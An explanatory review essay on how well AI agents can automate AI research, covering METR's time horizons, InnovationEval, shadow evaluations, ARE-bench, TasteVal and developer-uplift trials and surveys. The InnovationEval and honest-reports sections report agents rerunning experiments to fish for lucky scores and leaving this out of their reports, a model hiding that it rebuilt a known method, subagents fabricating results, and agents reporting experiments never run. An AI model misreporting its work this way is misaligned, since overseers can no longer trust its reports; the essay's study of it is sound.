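*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how seven models worked as well as what they achieved, because a final score does not show whether an agent had a good idea early, stumbled on one late, or found one and then lost it. Each model attempted each of 36 tasks three times, with a limit of 2 to 12 hours per attempt. The tasks included training models, speeding up software and writing CUDA code, which runs directly on GPUs. The study cost about $100,000 in model use.

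Li and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 1, relative to a deliberately weak starting program and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average of 0.739. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 on their average attempts but only 0.122 on their best of three. So the weaker models could often find a good solution, but less reliably. Where an automatic grader can pick the best attempt, a company can partly make up for this by running an agent several times. That is harder in research where identifying the best attempt takes a lot of time or money.

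The study then breaks the process into three parts. "Solution framing" measures how well an agent finds strong approaches early, "execution" how well it turns ideas into working code, and "feedback control" how well it keeps its best result and recovers from changes that make things worse. All seven models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on execution, but only between 0.47 and 0.61 on solution framing. On model-training tasks, nearly all of the agents' code ran, but they had more trouble keeping their improvements than on any other kind of task. On CUDA tasks, they struggled to find any effective approach.

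Li and colleagues conclude that current agents are more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers. They base this partly on the best solution from each model on each task. Only 3 of these 252 solutions contained a novel method, and most of the others adapted or combined known techniques.

This number is hard to interpret because language models judged the novelty, and the study gives no figure for how often human experts would produce a novel method in the same few hours. The agents were also scored only on performance, and a familiar technique is usually the safer choice, so they had no reason to try for a novel one. The models were the latest available when the study began in June 2026, but they predate Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

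It is also unclear how much novelty AI research needs. Clark argues that the field advances mostly by enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with only an occasional new idea on the scale of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If so, AI that optimizes tirelessly could automate a large share of the work. Clark accepts that progress without new ideas would be slower, and estimates at least a 60% chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

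### METR's time horizon

Unlike the ECI, METR's time horizon has a natural unit, the time that a task takes a person. To build the measure, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

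chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because the model has a 50% chance of success when t = h. If b were 1, for example, a model with a 12-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on a 3-hour task. METR also publishes an 80% horizon for readers who care about reliability.

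The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares the agent with a new employee or contractor who has never seen the project, and an experienced researcher on a familiar project would need less time for the same work. The tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic check, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can do every 12-hour job.

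Clark lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but after enlarging the suite in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (METR, 2026). Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, compared with about 17 for doubling every 89 days.

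Measurements became much less precise soon afterwards. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to locate the point where it fails half the time, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR also had to guess the human time more often for the longest tasks, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally but concluded that progress had been much faster than expected. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

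Some of the uncertainty comes from the analysis. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. The January revision reduced the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the times people took to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend up or down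 without changing its slope. The trend would be wrong if METR had recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

A doubling of the time horizon also may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the rise from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive than it looks, but not the rise since then, which took place where longer tasks are harder.

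The 80% horizon is another reason for caution about the jump to 12 hours. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend, pointed out that Opus 4.6 was well above the earlier trend at 50% but close to it at 80%. The two measures had previously risen together, so part of the jump may be noise.

In November, METR extended the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

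### Why scored tests saturate and what they leave out

On SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The test is saturated, and the few remaining failures may be due to faults in the test itself. Clark notes that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of images for testing computer vision, are wrong or ambiguous.

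Scores rise so quickly partly because grading is automatic. Developers can use the same kind of grader as a reward in reinforcement learning, so models improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that an agent can also write its own tests as it works and revise its code until they pass. Poor decisions do little damage, because the tests expose them and the agent can try again.

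The post describes the author's own trials in early 2026. On two big software projects that were easy to check, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, they had to improve something already well optimized, and they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They did worse on the research task because they were not good at finding ideas and choosing among them, and they spent most of their effort on small adjustments.

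Redwood Research estimates that the time horizon for easily checked software work with little need for new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, while the horizon for a random task inside an AI company was perhaps a half to a third as long as on the suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between METR's results and company work is far larger. At 80% reliability, it finds that horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those projections start from models' ECI scores, so the ratios include any extrapolation error as well as the real difference between tests and company work. Even a twofold or threefold gap means that a horizon measured on METR's suite does not directly show how long a research project an agent can take over.

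Little current AI research is both easy to check and free of new ideas. Redwood Research puts in this category writing a fast version of an already specified experiment, building internal tools and improving prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most other research needs either an expensive experiment to check it or judgement to design and interpret it. A short test also cannot include a training run that costs millions of dollars, where an agent would have to decide whether the experiment was worth the money before seeing any score.

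Test designers can include tasks that require more judgement, but they then can't grade the results automatically. For one of the new tasks in its November update, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI. Its own researchers assessed these evaluations and found none of them useful.

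## Tests of open-ended research and research judgment

In open-ended research, nobody knows in advance which approach will work, and often nobody can define success precisely. An agent has to decide what to try, when to give up on it and whether the result is worth reporting. Three groups tested these skills on AI research in 2026. Agents failed to find a strong new method or write a publishable paper, but one model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

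### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval measures whether an agent can find an improvement as useful as one that human researchers recently published. For the first results, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent did the whole project, from the first idea to the write-up, without internet access and with 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one chip for about four months.

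The human standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026), which neither model had seen. SDPO shows a model written feedback on an answer it has just produced, then recalculates how likely the model would be to write each word of that answer given the feedback. Training moves the model towards those revised probabilities, so it learns which parts of the answer to change as well as whether the whole answer succeeded.

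Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. On a generous reading, its technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. But the technique made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the legitimate part of the gain was 15% of SDPO's. Fable 5's technique achieved no gain.

The agents' own reports were more favorable. When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from chance. If a method is useless but scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which looks like an improvement to anyone who sees only that run.

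The transcripts show that both models recognised this problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the metrics, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed or both. Owen and Bye can't tell whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, a person would have to check all of the work, which reduces the benefit of delegating it.

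GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Owen and Bye finished their write-up. The SDPO paper was probably in both models' training data, so they no longer had to come up with the idea. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its report did not mention this. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, abandoned it after several bad results and then presented a different change that contributed little. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original SDPO results.

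So finding the idea was not the agents' only difficulty. Agents are good at writing code that runs, as Li and colleagues found, but a new training method can run without errors and still fail to help. SDPO's results also depend on the setting, and Hübotter and colleagues found that it can do worse than a standard method when the model being trained is weak. A few bad early runs were therefore a poor reason for Fable 5.1 to give up on it.

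InnovationEval includes no human attempt under the same conditions. SDPO is a published success, and a human team with the same instructions and 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed to match it. The result shows that these agents could not reliably make as much progress as a good paper, but it does not show how they compare with a typical researcher.

### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with "shadow evaluations". An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

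The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting when a type of model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from the data it was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each paper's research question for six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 to spend on model use, additional credit for GPUs and full access to the web.

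The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews, and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents failed in what they did next:

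- They gave up on good ideas too soon. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. It had more than 100 hours left, but never returned to looking for one.
- They misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as important findings.
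- They responded badly to criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but did not redesign the research.
- They managed their resources poorly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline.
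- They lost track of instructions. They ignored rules about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection.

If a model can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could train it to do better research by using its judgement as a reward in reinforcement learning. The AI reviews are weak evidence that models can recognise good research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

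Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report, includes the objection that a harness with tighter controls would solve some of the problems. To check whether the harness was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Sol used more realistic data, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and again produced nothing novel. This makes the harness a less likely explanation, although Kirgis and colleagues spent less time adapting Codex. They also could not test Fable 5 properly, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities on frontier AI R&D. The same limits may have affected Fable 5's result on InnovationEval.

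The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The study also required the agents to produce a paper, so an agent that had found nothing useful could not simply report failure. This may have encouraged the detector agent to turn its failed attempts into a general claim.

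### Honest and misleading reports

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the main agents to deceive their reviewers. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The main agents delegated parts of the work to subagents, which made up or misrepresented results five times. The main agents had instructions to check this work and caught all five cases.

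These agents behaved better than those in InnovationEval, perhaps because their incentives were different. An agent that has to beat a number can gain from a lucky run, while an agent writing for a critical reviewer has reason to qualify its claims. The studies also used different models and instructions, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

*Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), Le Fil IA's AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, describes a third test, in which nine agents wrote 135 papers on open questions from US national laboratories. None of the papers met all the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check. Several agents reported experiments they had not run. The summary does not give the number of invented experiments, so 114 is not a count of fabricated papers.

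### Joining a project already under way

A company's researchers can give an agent part of a project, such as repairing a script or adding an experiment, provided that the agent respects decisions the team has already made. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 such tasks, built from researchers' recorded sessions with agents. Each task starts from a real request made partway through a project. The agent receives the project's files as they were at that moment, including outdated drafts and failed attempts, and a summary of the earlier requests that still apply.

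A task counts as a success only if the agent's work passes every item on a checklist. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 66.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 56.9%, while the other five models scored below 40%. In one task, the agent had to repair a failed training run. Two attempts got the training going again, but one of them also changed calculations that the research method depended on, which someone checking only that the program ran would have missed.

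Three of the weaker models passed about 69% of the tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general good practice. When the checklist also covered earlier decisions and the existing files, the models' success rates fell to between 28% and 40%. Designing and running experiments were two of the three hardest stages of research for every model. The agents had a summary of the relevant decisions, so forgetting a long conversation cannot fully explain their failures. ARE-bench gives no success rate for people, who also make mistakes when working on other people's projects.

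### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to test research judgement separately from programming. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem and tests the other two skills. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, and the process repeats until the model has used 40 hours on one H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

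Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight real tasks secret, but they published a similar one that they did not use. In that task, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small model. The aim is for the model to predict good text equally well in all nine. The researcher might test different spam filters or how often to repeat the Zulu text, which makes up only 12 million tokens.

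The study recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The experts had the same coding agent and the same limits, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The main measure is

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach it

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, which on average is like taking about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because a model's results often differ enormously between tasks.

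The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before then. However, the quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Both trends can be true because progress usually slows during a project. Suppose an expert makes 95% of the improvement in the first 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that works only slightly better could reach the expert's final score in 20 hours, for a multiplier of 2. The three-month figure therefore indicates how quickly AI is getting better at saving computing power, but the results are not necessarily improving at the same pace.

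Saving computing power could still matter a great deal, because a shortage of chips for experiments may be a bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate into Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress in algorithms would sustain itself across most of the range of values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still received a third of the spending, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. The calculation assumes that taste improves as fast in real frontier research as it does on TasteVal.

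TasteVal's tasks are easier to judge than most real research because the model can see a reliable score after each experiment. In a variation on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and did not explain how they calculated it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the model because the human experts had not faced the harder version.

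The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The strongest human researchers measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The agents in InnovationEval repeated their runs, but used the variation to improve their reported scores.

Li and colleagues found few novel methods but had no human comparison, which TasteVal also provides. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 final submissions from 18 AI models, along with submissions from human experts. It found no newly invented component in either group, so a lack of invention on projects this short does not distinguish AI from people. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known techniques and 8% changed a known technique.

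Anthropic built a different benchmark, TASTE, to measure how well AI systems choose research problems, which none of this covers. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with the experienced researchers behind the benchmark on which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. The benchmark's answers are those researchers' opinions, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded.

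### Why TasteVal and InnovationEval seem to disagree

| | InnovationEval | Shadow evaluations | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's job | Find a method that beats a strong existing one | Answer an open question and write a paper | Choose experiments that raise a given score |
| Who writes the code | The model under test | The model under test | Always Opus 4.8 |
| Main models | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | 20 models, up to Opus 5.5 |
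| Limits | 3,000 GPU-hours | Six days and $3,000 of model use | 40 GPU-hours and 120 hours |
| Human standard | One successful paper | Acceptance at a leading conference | The best expert under the same limits |
| Best result | 15% of SDPO's gains, or 35% on a generous reading | 2 out of 6 | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |

Little of the difference comes from TasteVal's best model being newer than the two that Owen and Bye mainly tested. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7 on TasteVal, with an interval that includes 1, but it failed on InnovationEval even with some knowledge of the answer. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84, close to that of the best human experts.

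The fixed coding agent does not seem to explain much either. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do its own coding, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as before. But they tested this only on TasteVal's own tasks, and SDPO may be harder to implement than anything in them.

The more important differences between the tests are their starting points and human standards. TasteVal measures each model's progress from a deliberately weak first solution, so combining known techniques can produce large gains. InnovationEval starts from a strong method, which leaves less to gain from combining them. TasteVal also compares the model with a person who has the same 40 GPU-hours, while InnovationEval compares it with a method that has already proved good enough to publish.

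The results are compatible because an agent can be better than an expert at choosing the next experiment in a short project with a clear score, and still be unable to turn a vague goal into a new method that works. A company could benefit from the first skill now by having people choose the problems and check the conclusions, but full automation would require both skills.

### Small samples and outdated models

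InnovationEval covers one innovation, and the shadow evaluations cover two papers. The agents might have done better on other questions, especially ones that need less creativity. TasteVal has eight tasks and many more runs, but extra runs on the same tasks can't show whether those tasks represent AI research as a whole. The tasks are secret, so outsiders can't judge this.

More tests would be expensive, mainly because of the people involved. On TasteVal, an average human attempt cost $9,123, including salary, compared with $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5. The model might do even better if it could spend as much as the experts. For each shadow evaluation, researchers who wrote an unpublished paper have to spend days reviewing the result.

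New models can also make the findings out of date before people read them. If TasteVal's three-month doubling continued, a multiplier measured six months ago would be a quarter of the current one. Nobody has repeated InnovationEval or the shadow evaluations often enough to know whether the skills they test are improving as fast. Repeating InnovationEval also requires new material, since a model that has read about SDPO can no longer discover it. Owen and Bye plan to expand the test, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models on a larger set of papers.

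## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up researchers and programmers

People still direct most AI research, so its pace depends on how much agents help them as well as on what agents can do alone. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to measure this uplift, because it randomly assigns whether a person may use AI on a given task. Asking people how much faster they have become costs much less, and most of the figures AI companies publish come from such surveys.

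### The 2025 trial of open-source developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined each task before the draw, writing longer code or splitting one job into several could not make AI look more helpful.

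Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This means they worked 0.84 times as fast with AI, although they believed they were working 1.25 times as fast. Experts in economics had predicted a time saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

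The slowdown is weak evidence about current agents because the models are long out of date, fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and they were working on large projects with strict standards that they already knew very well. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured speed is harder to dismiss, because they had just done the work and were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

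### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the original trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include zero.

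METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they were leaving some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

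This bias could be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. AI saves 34% of the time across all ten tasks, but if the developer withholds those three from the trial, it will measure a saving of only 10%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in the tasks that developers submitted. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a great deal, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. Expectations predicted some of the gain, but the speed-up was fairly small even on the promising tasks. The analysis cannot cover tasks that nobody submitted.

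Agents also made task time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long the original task had taken. One completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to manual work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial is "now unreliable". A refusal to work without AI is some evidence of its value, but people may also refuse because working by hand has become tedious.

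Researchers can also estimate speedup from records of agent sessions, which doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. But these figures cover only work that people had chosen to give to an agent, and they depend on the model's guesses about human time.

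### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has published or disclosed much higher figures, which its staff estimated for themselves.

| Date | Model | Respondents | Reported productivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Median 2 times, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
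| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 130, in a Slack poll | About 4 times |
| October 2026 | The most capable internal model | Staff voting with emoji on Slack | Average about 12 times |

The increase from 2 to 12 is not a reliable trend, because the respondents and the format changed along with the model. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence. The polls were informal, and colleagues can normally see emoji votes.

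Anthropic's estimates of its overall speed-up have been much lower. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 podcast interview that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, weeks before METR published its account of the polls that averaged 12.

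Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had not explained what "productivity uplift" meant in the Mythos survey. A fourfold uplift could mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which could be a far smaller gain. Redwood Research guessed that the uplift in the first sense was about 1.55 times.

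The difference arises because AI changes which tasks people do. Imagine a researcher whose core work normally takes 40 hours a week. With an agent it takes 25, and the next step has to wait for a training run. The researcher spends the other 15 hours on a set of interactive charts that would have taken 135 hours by hand, but that add only a fifth to the value of the week's work. There are then three defensible answers to the question of how much AI helped:

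- The core work went 1.6 times as fast.
- Everything the researcher did would have taken 175 hours by hand, or 4.4 times as long.
- The week's work was worth 1.2 times as much.

Extra tasks are not always marginal. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

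From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers from many organisations and asked separately how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. METR (2026) reports a median speed gain of 3x, but median value gains of only 1.4x to 2x, depending on how the question was worded. One question asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to hire to replace them. Such questions are harder to answer, but they come closer to measuring what matters for research progress.

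Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was also far from random.

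### A survey as evidence of safety

Anthropic used the February survey of 16 people to estimate productivity and, more consequentially, to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on asking staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The company reported that none of them believed the model could, and used the result to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

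METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the survey provided little evidence for that conclusion. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people could all have chosen it while believing there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job. The wording also invited low answers. The survey's introduction told staff that Anthropic would use their answers to rule the higher risk level in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

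Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of these conversations, and following up only the worrying answers can bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question again, so "none" was inaccurate.

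METR also objected to the argument itself, because a survey about replacing a whole researcher could miss an enormous speedup. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, research could speed up that much while people still chose its direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests had found the model incapable of such research and nobody had reported otherwise after months of public use. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "<1% chance". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

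### From more code to faster research

Output records can replace people's impressions, but they have to be converted into estimates of research output. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a July note for METR whose title begins "Because 8 ≈ e²", Kwa (2026) tried to estimate what this increase implies for a researcher's total output.

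Suppose that researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, if they now produce M times as much code, their uplift is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes an elasticity of substitution σ of exactly 1 between code and other work. Nobody knows the true value, but it makes surprisingly little difference here. Changing σ slightly from 1 changes the logarithm of U by about

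β(1 − β) × ((ln M)² / 2 − ln M) × (σ − 1)

The middle bracket is zero when ln M = 2, so M = e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. The table shows why the answer is so stable.

| Elasticity σ | How much faster coding must be per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (borderline) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
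| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is of limited use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding. Agents must then be extremely fast to produce eight times as much code, and researchers gain a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers will do more coding, so a smaller gain in code per hour would explain the same output. Data on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would show which case is closer to the truth.

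The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 after asking people what seemed reasonable. At 0.3 the same formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and at 0.7 it gives 4.3. The formula also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI speeds up the most important code less than the rest, Kwa's range falls to 2.3 to 2.7. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, and adjusting for that too lowers the range to about 1.8 to 2.1.

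Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who helped lead the 2025 trial, suggested that after removing padding and nearly useless code, the real increase might be closer to 2.5 times than 8. The simple formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. But Kwa may have underestimated the uplift, because agents help with more than code. If they made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

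To convert uplift into research speed, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed = (uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling research speed requires an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents behind these figures are guesses, and Redwood Research considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast.

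Redwood Research attributes about a third of the models' progress to larger training runs rather than to research. With that adjustment, Kwa's figure of 1.77 corresponds to progress about 1.5 times as fast, and the fourfold uplift from the Mythos survey corresponds to progress about 1.75 times as fast.

With the same constants, the October average of 12 corresponds to an acceleration of about 3. METR's November assessment put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier rate, which corresponds to an uplift of a little over 5 if AI caused all of the increase. The poll result of 12 and the acceleration of 2 are therefore much less contradictory than they first appear. The gap between the two uplifts does not prove that staff overestimated by a factor of two, because they were comparing themselves with people who had no AI, while METR was comparing the company with a period when AI already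 helped somewhat.

### What a decisive trial would involve

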